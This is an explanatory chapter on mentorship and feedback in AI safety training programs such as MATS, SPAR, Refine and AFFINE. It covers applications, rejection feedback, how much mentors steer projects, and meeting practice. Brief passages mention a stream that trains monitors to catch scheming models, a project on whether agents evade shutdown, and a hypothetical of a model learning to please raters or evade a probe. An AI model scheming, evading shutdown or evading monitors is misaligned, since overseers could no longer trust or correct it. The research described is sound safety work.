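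By the 2025 round, the application had become a small research project. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him what they had learned, with up to two more hours for a summary. About 32 people then entered a five-week exploration phase, with three part-time weeks of preparation and a two-week sprint, and about eight of them went on to the twelve-week research phase. The share who advanced had fallen from one in three to one in four. The next round followed the same plan, with about 32 people due to take part in an online phase from February 2 to March 6, 2026, according to the mailing-list announcement *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025).

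Nanda reports that people benefit from the phase even if they go no further. The median participant rated it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though this rating includes people who got through. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people he did not choose found other MATS mentors as a result, and he helped eight to ten more turn their sprint projects into papers. These figures come from his own advertisement for the program and may be somewhat flattering, but a paper or a new mentor is much more than a rejected applicant usually gets.

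Nanda warned that some participants find the competition in this phase very stressful, although people are generally kind and cooperative. Participants have to find partners for the sprint among the people they are competing with. He also said earlier participants had told him he can be fairly blunt with feedback. It probably helps that everyone knows the odds from the start, so a blunt comment in the second week isn't the first sign of trouble.

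The timing of decisions also matters. A prospective applicant to an earlier round had heard of trainees who kept their summer free for MATS, then learned only near the end of the training phase that they couldn't stay. In 2025, Nanda scheduled his decisions for November 6, six days after the sprint and two months before the research phase. For summer 2026, the exploration phase ended about three months before the main program began, which gave people more time to find something else.

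Some of Nanda's trainees applied through MATS's general process, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of them in the summer 2026 round. Fourteen fell below the central cutoff, but eight of those 14 were still ranked by a stream, compared with 19 percent of all Empirical applicants who reached the streams. This may not show that five weeks of research reveal ability that an application form misses, because Nanda may have ranked some or all of the eight himself after the sprint. In that case, the figures only confirm that his criteria differ from the language model's.

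### What rejected applicants hear

Project leads rejected by AI Safety Camp usually know what the organizers objected to, because they received comments and the offer of a call before hearing the decision. SPAR applicants learn very little about why they were rejected, and rejected MATS applicants often have to guess the reason.

In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, mic (2024) describes being rejected in earlier rounds and wondering whether applying to more mentors would have helped. In 2024, mic interviewed with twelve mentors and received five offers, an unusually high number. Mic concluded only after this that the real obstacle had probably been a lack of exciting experience in AI safety research. Mic also found that written answers mattered less than expected, while suggesting good research ideas during the interview mattered a lot. If the mentors had known that lack of experience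 was the reason for the first rejection, a single sentence of feedback might have taught mic this at the time.

Even in the successful round, mic often got a rejection after an interview that had seemed to go reasonably well. Each mentor could take only a handful of people, and mic came to approach the interviews more calmly. Someone with only one or two interviews would find it much harder to tell bad luck from a weakness. Mic's account also comes from someone who ended up with five offers, and people who gave up after their first rejection are less likely to write about it.

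MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for the cohort that starts in January 2027 lists three ways to send feedback to the program's staff and board, but does not mention feedback to rejected applicants. Applications were due September 6 and offers go out in early to mid-November, so applicants may wait two months for a decision.

Nanda tried to make his 12-hour application task worth doing even for people he rejects, and he publishes successful past applications with advice on how he evaluates them. Some unsuccessful applicants told him they enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research. Others presumably felt they had lost two working days but had less reason to tell him.

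### Comments for everyone, for finalists or for nobody

The time each choice takes depends mostly on how many people a program turns down. The table shows the time for MATS's summer 2026 round, assuming 30 minutes per person.

| Who gets comments | People without an offer | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2,077 | 1,039 |
| Everyone who reached the streams | 678 | 339 |
| Everyone with a test or interview | 393 | 197 |
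| The waitlist only | 63 | 32 |

Writing comments for every applicant would take one person about 26 weeks, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year. A program that attempts this at that scale will either miss its dates or give the job to people who can't do it well. AI Safety Camp can comment on everything because it receives a few dozen documents and its applicants can still use the comments to get in. A program with a few dozen applicants and a revision period should probably do the same.

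When a program comments on no applications, it saves staff time, but applicants get no advice in return for their work. MATS estimates that its general application for autumn 2026 takes one to two hours. If the summer form took about as long, its 2,203 applicants spent a total of 2,200 to 4,400 hours on it, before any tests or interviews. Many will apply again. According to MATS's overview, returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mostly because a larger share of them get through the early stages. The data don't show whether they improved or were already strong enough to try again, but either way some of them could have used advice.

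For a large program, giving comments to finalists seems the best compromise. The reviewers have already talked to these people or read their work, so they have something specific to say, and the finalists have put the most work into applying. When another program added automatic feedback to its new first-round test, a past applicant told the organizers that honest comments after the later rounds were even more important because those rounds took so much time. The organizers allowed people to take the test just for the feedback but asked that not too many do so.

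The main objection is that finalists need help least. Ines would get nothing on her first attempt, while someone who narrowly missed a place would get half an hour of a mentor's attention. Prepared lines of feedback can fill part of this gap, and a program that scores every application against a rubric could use the scores to choose which line to send. The line should explain the program's choice, not judge the applicant. "We gave most places to people with more research experience" is true and useful, but "You are not ready for research" goes far beyond what an application can show, given how little of the mentors' later ratings the applications explained.

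A program can also give much of its advice before the deadline, in one document that reaches every applicant. AI Safety Camp links to four accepted proposals in its template, and Nanda's examples serve the same purpose. Before promising individual comments, an organizer should write ten and time the work. Programs should send decisions first and comments later to applicants who ask for them, so that a slow reviewer doesn't delay anyone's plans.

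Suppose a MATS stream turns Ines down after an interview. If the mentor writes only that there were many strong applicants, she may drop a good idea or keep a bad one. If the mentor liked the idea but had only two places, it takes a minute to write, "Your experiment was sound. We chose two people who had already trained probes on larger models." Ines then knows to keep the idea and get that experience. If the idea was the problem, the mentor could write, "When we asked what result would convince you that the probe had failed, you didn't have an answer." She can then work on a better answer before she applies to the next program.

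## Deciding how much a mentor steers the project

After a program accepts a participant, she and her mentor have to decide what she will work on. Some mentors assign a project, some offer a list, some reshape an idea the participant brings, and some leave the choice to her. How they decide affects the feedback she gets for the rest of the program. A mentor who designed the experiment can criticize it in detail from the first week, but one who is new to the idea has to start by asking what it is for.

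### How MATS mentors describe themselves

MATS mentors write personal fit statements to tell applicants how they work and whom they are looking for. MATS calls its mentorship "intentionally varied", and the 2026 statements support this description.

Some mentors choose the project themselves but leave participants room to shape it. According to MATS, the mentors of a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks from real incidents assign the direction and promise "significant tactical freedom". In another stream, which trains monitors to catch AI models that scheme (secretly pursue their own aims), everyone works on the same project and joins two one-hour calls a week. The mentor told MATS applicants that, in the best case, after a few weeks they would understand the project better than the mentor and have a clear idea of where it should go.

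Other mentors offer a list of projects, and even mentors at the same organization differ in how firmly they hold to it. On the same MATS page, one Google DeepMind mentor has participants work in teams of two or three on projects from a predefined list and warns them not to expect to pursue their own ideas. Another Google DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects but will consider a participant's own idea if it is promising and well argued. This mentor is "generally quite hands-off", expects participants to own the project fully, and asks them to treat suggested experiments as advice, not orders.

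The Anthropic stream adds a trial period. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the stream starts with dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations pitching projects. Participants get about a week to try some before submitting their preferences. From the second week they are on a project, with the person who pitched it as their primary mentor. They can also pitch their own projects. The trial week is useful because a project that sounds good in a short pitch can turn out to need data that nobody has.

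In the middle of the range, the mentor and participant work out the project together. One mentor in MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track, who studies how advanced AI could enable dangerous biotechnology, starts by asking what the participant is interested in. They pick a broad area from a few the mentor proposes, then narrow it to a well-defined question, using the mentor's sense of which questions are tractable and valuable. The participant then runs the project, and the two of them adjust it as it develops. According to MATS, Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents and trust, tells participants about the current state of his research, hears what interests them and aims to settle on a topic by the second week.

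A few streams leave the choice of project almost entirely to participants. One in the MATS strategy track studies how people could gradually lose economic power to AI. Its mentors describe three possible projects, and applicants either refine one of them or propose their own. The mentors expect the best work to come from "self-directed fellows pursuing their own research taste", but they must approve each project and may ask a participant to change its scope.

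Mentors wrote these descriptions to attract applicants, so the descriptions show what mentors intend to do. The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from a survey of the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which Rocket and colleagues asked how much mentors influenced the choice of project. The most common answer was that mentors "shaped" the research. Some mentors had more influence and assigned topics or presented a list. MATS has since described the usual arrangement in similar terms, writing in its account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25 that mentors select the participants, "who often select specific research projects".

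Shaping a project takes time, and mentors differed in how much they gave. Participants in the winter 2023–24 survey reported that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them and an average of 3.0, so a few mentors must have spent far more than the rest. Some participants wanted more steering than they got. One told Rocket and colleagues that having a mentor who knew the project only at a high level was great for intellectual freedom, but that more involvement would have been useful. Another had two mentors and found neither arrangement satisfactory. The participant realized too late that the first mentor wanted code and no questions about the bigger picture. The participant got on better with the second mentor, but that mentor left the direction so open that the participant felt mostly alone.

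The happiest participants had mentors with strong views on direction. One said their mentor consistently gave good advice about which directions to prefer, and that their research would have been far less valuable if they had worked alone. Another praised a mentor who set an ambitious agenda and kept encouraging the team to drive it forward and contribute their own ideas. These participants may be crediting their mentors for projects that would have gone well anyway.

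Mentors also have their own reasons to steer. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would have given up to take on another participant, 95 percent said time on their own projects. Mentors also commonly named progress on those projects as a benefit of mentoring. When a participant works on a problem close to the mentor's own, the mentor gets some of that time back and already knows the literature and the usual bugs. On a more distant problem, the mentor has neither advantage and may give worse advice.

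### From teams' topics to research leads at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp initially left the choice of topics to participants. At the first camp, in 2018, participants who already knew the field well proposed topics and formed teams around them. Later editions admitted people who had spent less time thinking about which problems to work on. Teams still chose their own topics, and they could contact someone from a list of willing mentors only after choosing. The organizers matched at most a few teams per camp with a suitable mentor.

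For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), independent researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from earlier editions of the camp, where projects took about a hundred hours of work. The teams made the decisions, and the typical mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report. Few mentors had put in many hours, which Steiner found understandable. He had expected mentorship to be an important part of what participants got out of the camp, and was surprised by how little they valued it. Participants most valued finding out whether research suited them.

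Steiner didn't report how many people he interviewed, and he talked mostly with people who liked the camp. Still, one of the camp's organizers later wrote that his description matched their view very well. The interviews show that mentorship did little when a mentor arrived after the team had chosen a topic and then gave it little time, not that mentorship is unimportant for beginners in general. The MATS participants who were disappointed with their mentors described much the same thing.

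By the time Steiner published, the camp had changed its format. From the sixth edition, mentors picked an open problem and people applied to work on it. Steiner suspected that the organizers wanted to help teams that had chosen bad projects and run into trouble, but he wasn't sure that better topics would make up for any loss of engagement. The camp's program coordinator replied to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* that the organizers had changed the format to serve mentors better, with mixed results. About three mentors were a little negative about mentoring a team, and about three were somewhat to very positive. At least half of the teams had explored angles that the mentors hadn't planned for.

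That last figure is hard to interpret. A team that drops the planned angle may have found a better one, or may have drifted because nobody was paying attention. Either way, a mentor doesn't steer a project just by picking the problem. The coordinator guessed that, compared with quick comments on a first proposal and a later draft, the mentors' involvement was somewhat more likely than not to increase the total amount of useful research. But the coordinator thought it made results that change the field's basic assumptions less likely.

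The camp has since put research leads in charge of both the projects and the teams, which probably addresses Steiner's main finding. A lead working on their own idea has more reason to show up every week than a senior researcher who agreed to be on a list. Leads have less experience, but the organizers' review of proposals makes up for some of that.

### Refine

Shimi founded Refine to test whether newcomers could develop their own research agendas if nobody steered them toward an existing one. He thought programs like MATS, which he called accelerated PhDs, were good at producing researchers for established agendas. But he argued in Conjecture's description of Refine that newcomers who learn the field from a mentor also absorb the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is, which makes it hard for them to explore very different approaches.

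Refine therefore assigned no mentors. Instead, Shimi acted as what he called a generalist mentor, someone who can see the value and the flaws in almost any approach. The five participants were paid to take part from August to October 2022. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks reading and debating, mostly about how science makes progress, and then ten weeks developing ideas.

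The participant explored each idea and then discussed it with Shimi, who asked what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If a promising new question came up, the participant pursued it. Otherwise, she wrote the idea up and started on a new one.

Suppose Ines had joined Refine with the idea that a model deceives someone only when it keeps a record of what that person believes. The idea assumes that researchers can find this record inside the model, and it is interesting because they could then probe for it directly in any kind of text. But a model might also mislead people out of habit, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Ines could then spend the next round asking which misleading answers depend on the listener's beliefs. An ordinary interpretability mentor might have told her on the first day to compare two datasets. She would have had a result sooner but been less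 likely to question what deception is.

Shimi had wanted to produce researchers with their own radically different agendas, but in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) he counted none among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on AI safety directly.

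Yet all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though others were negative. Shimi noted that some participants had already been working in the field. Asking participants only whether they would recommend Refine would have made it look like a complete success.

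Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing his goal carefully enough and found mistakes at every stage. He had advertised on the same websites and chat groups as everyone else, so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He should also have selected harder for people who wanted to start conceptual research immediately, could tolerate the difficulties of working independently, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

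The third mistake concerned the feedback itself. Shimi and the participants had mostly discussed two of his theoretical frameworks and the participants' ideas. Afterward, he thought that a program of this kind needed to start with explicit exercises:

- building a theory of change with its branches, which he called a "treeory of change"
- poking as many holes as possible in existing models of the alignment problem
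- taking a quick tour of the whole field's current research

He expected these exercises to make later feedback much more effective. A participant with a detailed picture of the problem can work out for herself how her ideas connect to it. Otherwise, the mentor spends much of each meeting doing that instead of assessing whether they work.

The diagnosis is plausible, but one cohort of five people can't confirm it. Shimi also wanted to produce more people like Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, which is a lot to expect in three months. MATS now has a Residency that supports researchers with ambitious agendas for 6 to 24 months, and it notes that foundational problems often take years. Refine's participants also spent much of their time on Shimi's own frameworks, so the program tested a different kind of steering more than the absence of steering.

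Shimi did not run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done, to the next generation. He also thought that MATS was doing a great job of bringing in conceptual researchers. In the comments on his account, one participant in the MATS pilot of 2021–22 recalled that it was more open-ended than later cohorts, and that this helped at the time.

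### AFFINE

Refine's participants knew that established researchers would judge their work at the end. In 2026, the organizers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the hardest parts of the alignment problem, tried to remove that pressure. They argued that most programs expect results within months, and that the only reliable way to get them that fast is to accept someone else's framing of the problem. They also expected AI systems to improve faster at well-specified research than at finding the right questions, which would make people who can find those questions more important.

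The thirty participants had varying familiarity with the field, and most had a background in science or engineering. The organizers told them that nobody would judge their output, but the participants didn't believe it. They kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and deliver that, because in most other places someone does judge output. The organizers solved the problem by telling them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on problems where they could make much progress in a month.

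A mentor who leaves a project open can run into the same difficulty. A participant told to work on whatever seems most important may spend two weeks guessing what the mentor wants. Saying "I want three questions from you by Friday, and I don't expect any of them to work" gives the participant more freedom, because she no longer has to guess.

AFFINE had about twenty mentors, some of whom came for only part of the month. They gave talks, workshops and personal advice, but they didn't direct participants' projects. Participants could use an app to mark topics they were willing to explain, and the organizers believe people learned most from each other. People who explain a concept to a peer have to put it in their own words, which is useful practice for questioning it.

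A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its impact on their model of the alignment problem. But the organizers admitted that they couldn't measure their main goal, getting participants to think more freely, and pointed to the number of whiteboards participants had filled. Readers should be cautious about the ratings, because Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic and Refine still missed its target.

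For the next seminar, the organizers want even fewer scheduled activities. They also plan to start more deliberately with the hard problems and the failures of existing models, much as Shimi recommended, and to teach skills such as builder-breaker, in which one side proposes a solution and the other tries to break it. They want each participant to have a mentor to contact for open-ended guidance. Both programs set out to do without the usual mentor, and the organizers of both later wanted more structure at the start.

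### SPAR

In SPAR, by contrast, mentors propose the projects. For its first round, in Berkeley in spring 2023, twelve researchers submitted proposals, and students and others applied to work on them. BASIS (2023), the Berkeley student group that organized the round, received 96 applications, and the mentors accepted 38. The projects were quite specific, such as a literature review on abstractions of computations or a study of whether trained agents evade shutdown. BASIS wanted mentors who had "implementation-ready" ideas but lacked the people to carry them out.

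Having mentors propose the projects works well when mentors and participants are inexperienced. According to Kairos (2025), the organization that now runs SPAR, mentors in the fall 2025 round needed no earlier mentoring experience and could spend as little as 2 hours a week. A new mentor can give useful feedback on her own research question much sooner than on a stranger's. She can also cancel the project after seeing the applications, which protects participants from a mentor who has lost interest.

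Participants still have a choice, but they make it when they apply. An applicant browsing SPAR's long list of projects has more topics to choose from than a participant whose MATS mentor proposes five, and she knows the topic before she commits. But she chooses before anyone has discussed the choice with her, so she can't learn much from making it.

When mentors set the projects, the organizers may not notice when one goes wrong. BASIS spent little time overseeing projects during the semester and regretted that it couldn't tell which ones were going off track. Organizers of a similar program in Oxford had taken a more active part in assigning tasks. A participant may not report the problem either. If the idea came from her mentor, she will probably assume that a bad result is her own fault rather than the plan's. The progress reports that SPAR now requires give organizers a chance to notice,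 provided that whoever reads them considers that the plan may be at fault.

A part-time program also has a practical reason to settle the topic before it starts. A MATS participant who takes two weeks to find a topic uses about 80 hours, a fifth of the ten-week program. Those 80 hours would have been most of an AI Safety Camp project, which took a hundred hours when Steiner wrote about it.

### Do steered participants defer too much?

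People who worry about the rapid growth of AI safety programs object that participants may defer to their mentors and never examine the assumptions behind the work. Shimi's argument for Refine was a version of this objection. If the objection is right, each mentor passes on a view of the problem to several people a year, some of whom become mentors themselves, and the field grows without gaining many independent opinions.

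Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, answered the objection in May 2023. MATS encouraged participants to own their projects and told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without taking that view on trust. Participants spent far more time with each other than with mentors. The seminars included speakers who disagreed with one another, and MATS tried to mix people from different streams in its housing and discussion groups. Several participants had changed mentors when their interests diverged. Everyone had to write a research plan.

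These measures are sensible, but Kidd offered no evidence that they work, and none of the programs has published a measure of deference. A participant can write a good research plan by copying her mentor's theory of change. MATS has since made its discussion groups optional, so participants who never look beyond their stream can now skip one of the places where they would have met other views. Rocket and colleagues also reported that mentors' endorsements counted toward extensions in the winter 2023–24 cohort, which gave participants a reason to agree with their mentors.

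The choice of mentors also steers participants, even if they choose freely afterward. In the same cohort, 52 percent of the final presentations involved interpretability. Rocket and colleagues pointed out that MATS had about 60 participants in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally shift the whole field. MATS planned to reduce the share of interpretability and to set up an advisory board for selecting mentors. A program that wants more varied views can probably do more by varying its mentors than by asking each mentor to steer less.

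One reader of Kidd's post made the opposite complaint. If the field is making any progress, the reader argued, beginners should expect to learn from experienced people and at first to defer to them, because otherwise they will rely on equally inexperienced peers, which is worse. MATS answered that it generally didn't accept participants without a mentor, because a mentor's knowledge is so useful for getting original researchers started. Both sides agree that beginners benefit from learning what experienced researchers know. Ines, for example, can't usefully disagree with her mentor about probes until she knows why her mentor likes them.

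A mentor can find out whether a participant is deferring by asking why the project matters. Suppose Ines replies, "Because a model's internals are more reliable than its outputs." She is repeating her mentor's opinion and couldn't defend it. After some discussion she might say, "A model can learn to write whatever raters like, and the probe doesn't depend on what it writes. But if we train the model against the probe, it may learn to evade the probe too." She still agrees with her mentor, but she now knows what would change her mind. Even a mentor who assigns the whole project can ask this question in the second week.

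### Which style suits which participant

The table lists what speaks for each style and against it.

| Who chooses the project | Suits | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor assigns it | People doing their first project, or with few hours a week | Work starts at once, and the mentor knows the pitfalls | Little practice in choosing questions |
| Mentor offers a list | Good engineers without a strong preference | Some choice among projects that the mentor considers feasible | A short pitch says little about the daily work |
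| Mentor shapes the participant's idea | People with a rough idea and some knowledge of the field | Practice in judgment, with someone to catch the worst mistakes | Takes the mentor's time and one or more weeks of the program |
| Participant chooses freely | People with research experience and a direction of their own | Best chance of a new approach | Long stretches without results, and less expert feedback |

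Most beginners should probably start near the top of the table. No evidence suggests that people without research experience do well when left to find their own topic, and Shimi found that even carefully chosen participants needed more guidance than he had planned. Programs that allow full independence tend to be selective about who gets it. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, accepted 18 people in 2023, and only a handful worked without a mentor. The organizers set a fairly high bar for those cases and had to be excited about the proposed research.

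A program can't tell where someone belongs from technical skill alone. A physicist with a doctorate may need no help designing a study but have no idea which questions matter in AI safety, so a mentor could give her a list of questions and then let her work on her own. A student who has read about AI safety for years may know which questions matter but need help cutting an idea down to something she can finish. She will learn little from running someone else's experiment.

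Mentors also have to be honest about what they are good at. Arthur Conmy, who mentors interpretability projects, wrote in his statement for MATS that he enjoys being closely involved and finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. He would suit a participant who works quickly but often chooses the wrong next step, though not one who wants to be left alone. A mentor who gives an hour a week should be wary of promising to shape a vague idea, because Steiner's interviews suggest what a project gets from a mentor who doesn't have the time.

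The amount of steering can also change during a project. In MATS's plan for summer 2026, participants develop their directions with their mentors and become more independent over the program. For a first project, the mentor could assign the question and the first experiment, let the participant propose the second, and ask her halfway through what she would do if the project were hers. If her answer is better than the current plan, the mentor should let her switch to it.

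By the time Ines applies to MATS, she has a rough idea and some experience, so she should look for a mentor who shapes ideas. The fit statements will narrow the choice. In the interview she can ask, "What happened the last time someone in your stream wanted to change the project?" If the mentor can describe such a case and explain why the change was or wasn't a good idea, she will learn more from that answer than from the fit statement.

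## Criticizing work in progress at mentor meetings

Once a project has started, a participant gets most of her expert criticism in a weekly meeting of an hour or so with her mentor. She then spends the week acting on it, so misunderstanding a comment can waste days of work.

### How much time mentors give

In the winter 2023–24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, the median time spent communicating with mentors was 2.0 hours a week and the mean was 3.0. In 2026, a research manager in MATS's London office wrote that participants and mentors by default meet for just 30 minutes a week and discuss only what the participant has done and will do next.

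The two figures may not measure the same thing. The survey asked participants to estimate all the communication they had received, which would include Slack messages, while the research manager described the default length of one scheduled meeting, which mentors can exceed. The program has also grown, from 63 participants that winter to a planned 120 in summer 2026. The figures therefore do not establish that mentors' time has fallen by three quarters. MATS also promises applicants an hour a week, which contradicts the 30-minute default unless the hour includes group meetings.

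Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic run a MATS stream together. On their page for applicants, they contrast it with streams where participants get a half-hour call with a remote mentor. The table compares Turner and Cloud's arrangement with others that mentors have described. The SPAR entry comes from an older version of SPAR's site.

| Mentor or program | Weekly meetings | Other contact |
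|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski, MATS | 1 hour alone with each participant, 2 hours as a group | |
| AI control stream, MATS | 1 hour | Daily Slack updates, with replies to questions usually within 2 days |
| Arthur Conmy, MATS | 1 hour as a group | Fairly frequent extra meetings |
| Turner and Cloud, MATS | About 45 minutes with each participant | Weekly team lunch |
| Nanda, MATS | 1.5 hours with each pair | |
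| Physical biodefense stream, MATS | 30 to 60 minutes | Slack |
| SPAR | A team meeting, plus an individual meeting every week or two | |

Even the longer meetings are short compared with the work they cover. Over a ten-week program with about 400 hours of research, weekly meetings total ten hours if they last an hour and five if they last half an hour.

Mentors' help between meetings seems to matter a lot. In Rocket and colleagues' winter 2023–24 survey, one participant with a remote mentor spent the last weeks mostly giving updates in calls of 20 to 30 minutes, with almost no help on Slack, and said mentorship was a small part of the program's value. Another, whose mentor read the daily updates, answered questions and sent new ideas several times a week, called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. Two comments aren't enough to separate the effect of the messages from that of the mentor,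 but reading a short update takes a mentor only a few minutes.

### What to send before the meeting

Ethan Perez, who leads research at Anthropic and has mentored many MATS participants, published his default rules for the projects he supervises in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024). He asks junior collaborators to post an update in the project's Slack channel after every full day of work, covering what they did and how it went, what they will do next, and anything that is blocking or worrying them. He doesn't promise to answer, and he may take up to a week to reply to a message. He skims the updates so that he can step in when someone is spending time on the wrong thing. Without them, he would mostly have to wait for the weekly meeting.

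Perez asks for updates to include the full context of an experiment because he is involved in many projects and forgets the details. If one or two details are missing, he may be unable to interpret the result, and he may not see the clarification for another 12 hours or more.

Some researchers find this much reporting oppressive. One technical manager in London reportedly asked the team for written goals every morning, a report every evening and slides for a weekly meeting, and the team was unhappy. Perez lets people with two or more first-author papers work more independently, and is willing to reduce the updates later in a project. A mentor who asks for daily updates should also comment on some of them, because a beginner who never gets a reply will soon write them carelessly.

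For the meeting itself, Perez prefers slides. James Chua and John Hughes, former MATS participants who went on to work under Owain Evans and Perez, explain how to make them in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*. They start with a slide on what was decided at the last meeting and whether the new experiments worked. The mentor then knows whether to look for errors and missing controls in an experiment that worked or help find out why one failed. An agenda follows, with the most important topic first and a time for each.

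Chua and Hughes also show the exact prompt they gave the model and put error bars on their charts so that people in the meeting can criticize the experiment. Someone who sees only the conclusion can do little except agree or disagree with it. For a success rate p measured on N examples, they estimate the standard error as SE = √(p(1 − p)/N) and draw 95 percent confidence intervals that extend 1.96 × SE on each side.

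Suppose Ines's probe classifies 70 percent of her test texts correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. If she tested it on ten texts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.145, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 42 to 98 percent, so her probe may be no better than guessing. With 300 texts, the interval is 65 to 75 percent, and she has a result worth discussing. Perez advises using at least 300 examples when the signal has to be clean, and considers 1,000 fairly safe. Chua and Hughes point out that the formula ignores other sources of variation, such as the wording of the prompt.

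At first, Chua needed one to two days to make the slides for a meeting. He thought it was worth the time, because while making them he often noticed that he needed more samples or had forgotten a control. He now needs half a day. A reader of the advice objected that nobody should spend an hour to save the audience five minutes, and that crummy slides are fine. For a half-hour meeting, Ines could reasonably bring one chart, one prompt and a list of next steps. Meetings in the MATS stream on AI control require even less preparation and go through the participant's research log.

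Chua also asked a friend to look at his slides first, ideally someone with the same mentor who could predict the mentor's questions. Answering a question like "What do you mean by this term?" beforehand saves the first five minutes of the meeting.

### Running the meeting and recording what it decided

Perez leaves the agenda to the people doing the experiments, since they know best what needs discussion. He also asks them to bring a ranked list of next steps, even if they are unsure of it, because he thinks people who know less about a project find it easier to rank options than to invent them. This gives participants practice in choosing experiments, and lets the mentor criticize their choices as well as their results.

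A 45-minute meeting along these lines might go as follows for Ines. The timings are only an illustration.

1. The day before, she adds the new slides to the front of the project's single slide deck and sends her mentor the link.
2. In the first five minutes, her mentor reads the summary and tells her what to skip.
3. For the next 20 minutes, they examine her most important result. The mentor looks at the prompt and some of the raw texts, and asks what else could explain the numbers.
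4. For ten minutes, they go through her list of next experiments, and the mentor reorders it or crosses things out.
5. She then has five minutes for questions and requests, such as more computing power.
6. In the last five minutes, she reads the decisions back to her mentor and writes them on the slide that will open the next meeting.

The written decisions should include a reason for each experiment and the result that would make Ines and her mentor stop. "Try the probe on new texts" will mean little to either of them in a week. If the note is "Try the probe on 300 customer-service chats, and drop this training set if it scores below 60 percent," Ines will know what to do even if she can't reach her mentor. Reading the decisions back to her mentor takes a minute and lets the mentor correct her if she has mistaken a passing remark for an instruction.

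If the meeting lasts only 30 minutes, the mentee can send the summary and minor results by Slack and use the meeting for one result and the next steps. Perez warns that people tend to spend too long on whatever comes first, so the most important point should go at the top.

Participants have less opportunity in group meetings to admit that they are struggling or don't get on with a teammate. Perez therefore asks everyone to book a private conversation with him every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss. He says most people book too few meetings, and one of his later collaborators agreed that participants ask for his help much less than they should.

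### Weekly updates from the participant's side

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026) describes Boyd Kane's time in Turner and Cloud's stream of the ninth MATS program, from January to March 2026. The week revolved around Thursday morning, when the participants had just under an hour to present their experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. Kane found the meetings incredibly valuable for precise feedback but "often a little soul-crushing", because a full day's work sometimes turned out to have been doomed from the start.

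One remedy is to get criticism before doing the work. Kane writes that mentors have full-time jobs and are mostly unavailable, but answer messages when they have patches of free time. Kane advises replying at once when a mentor writes, because the mentor is probably free at that moment and feedback in the middle of the week is very valuable. Ines could go further and send her plan before she runs it. If she sent three sentences on Monday about what she will compare and what she expects to see, she might hear an objection on Tuesday instead of Thursday.

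Kane also regrets not keeping a log of mistakes. Kane made some errors in experiment setup several times and had to rerun otherwise sound experiments because of them. A participant could keep such a log next to her meeting notes and read it before sending each plan, so that her mentor would have fewer old errors to point out.

Kane wrote the account about two months after the program ended. Other participants pointed out that Kane worked much harder than most of the cohort. Someone with 20 hours a week would have much less to show at a Thursday meeting and might do better meeting every two weeks and sending more messages in between.

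### How mentors criticize

Mentors have written more about how participants should prepare than about their own way of giving criticism. The available accounts still show that mentors differ clearly in manner, pace and willingness to abandon a project.

Nanda warned applicants that he can be blunt. In *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), he writes that he often dismisses a paper because he sees a simple, boring explanation that went untested, and he estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless. He also thinks that telling people to try harder to be skeptical works badly, because researchers who aren't skeptical enough feel as if they are just doing research. A mentor who agrees with him should name a specific alternative explanation and ask for the test that would rule it out.

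Turner has a reputation for calm. A former participant quoted on Turner and Cloud's page says Turner creates a stress-free environment where it feels low-risk to have many ideas and change direction often. Others say that both mentors took their ideas seriously. Turner and Cloud chose these quotations to attract applicants, but Kane's independent account of the same stream fits them reasonably well. Kane had a great time there but still found Thursdays hard. Being told that an experiment was pointless hurts even when the mentor is calm and friendly.

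Perez cares most about speed. He wants to discuss an idea one day and hear the next day whether it worked, so he recommends keeping routine experiments under about 16 hours so that they can run overnight. He also publishes the rough weights he uses to judge collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 percent, driving the project's direction for 20 percent, clear communication for 5 percent and everything else for 5 percent. He gives execution even more weight for people on their first project, since he often sets the direction himself. Participants can use these weights to predict what he will criticize. If Ines spends three weeks designing a perfect experiment, Perez will probably criticize the time she spent before he comments on the design.

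Perez mostly reacts to proposals. His ideal collaborator suggests better next steps than he would have, so he can approve them with minor comments. He also advises people to build a mental model of what their mentor would say. Ines can practice this by writing down the objection she expects before each meeting. If her mentor raises a different one, she can use what she learned about the mentor's judgment in her next plan. The exercise requires a mentor who gives verdicts and reasons, because one who only asks questions leaves her guessing. But a beginner who hears only verdicts gets little practice finding flaws, so mentors should probably ask first and then say what they think.

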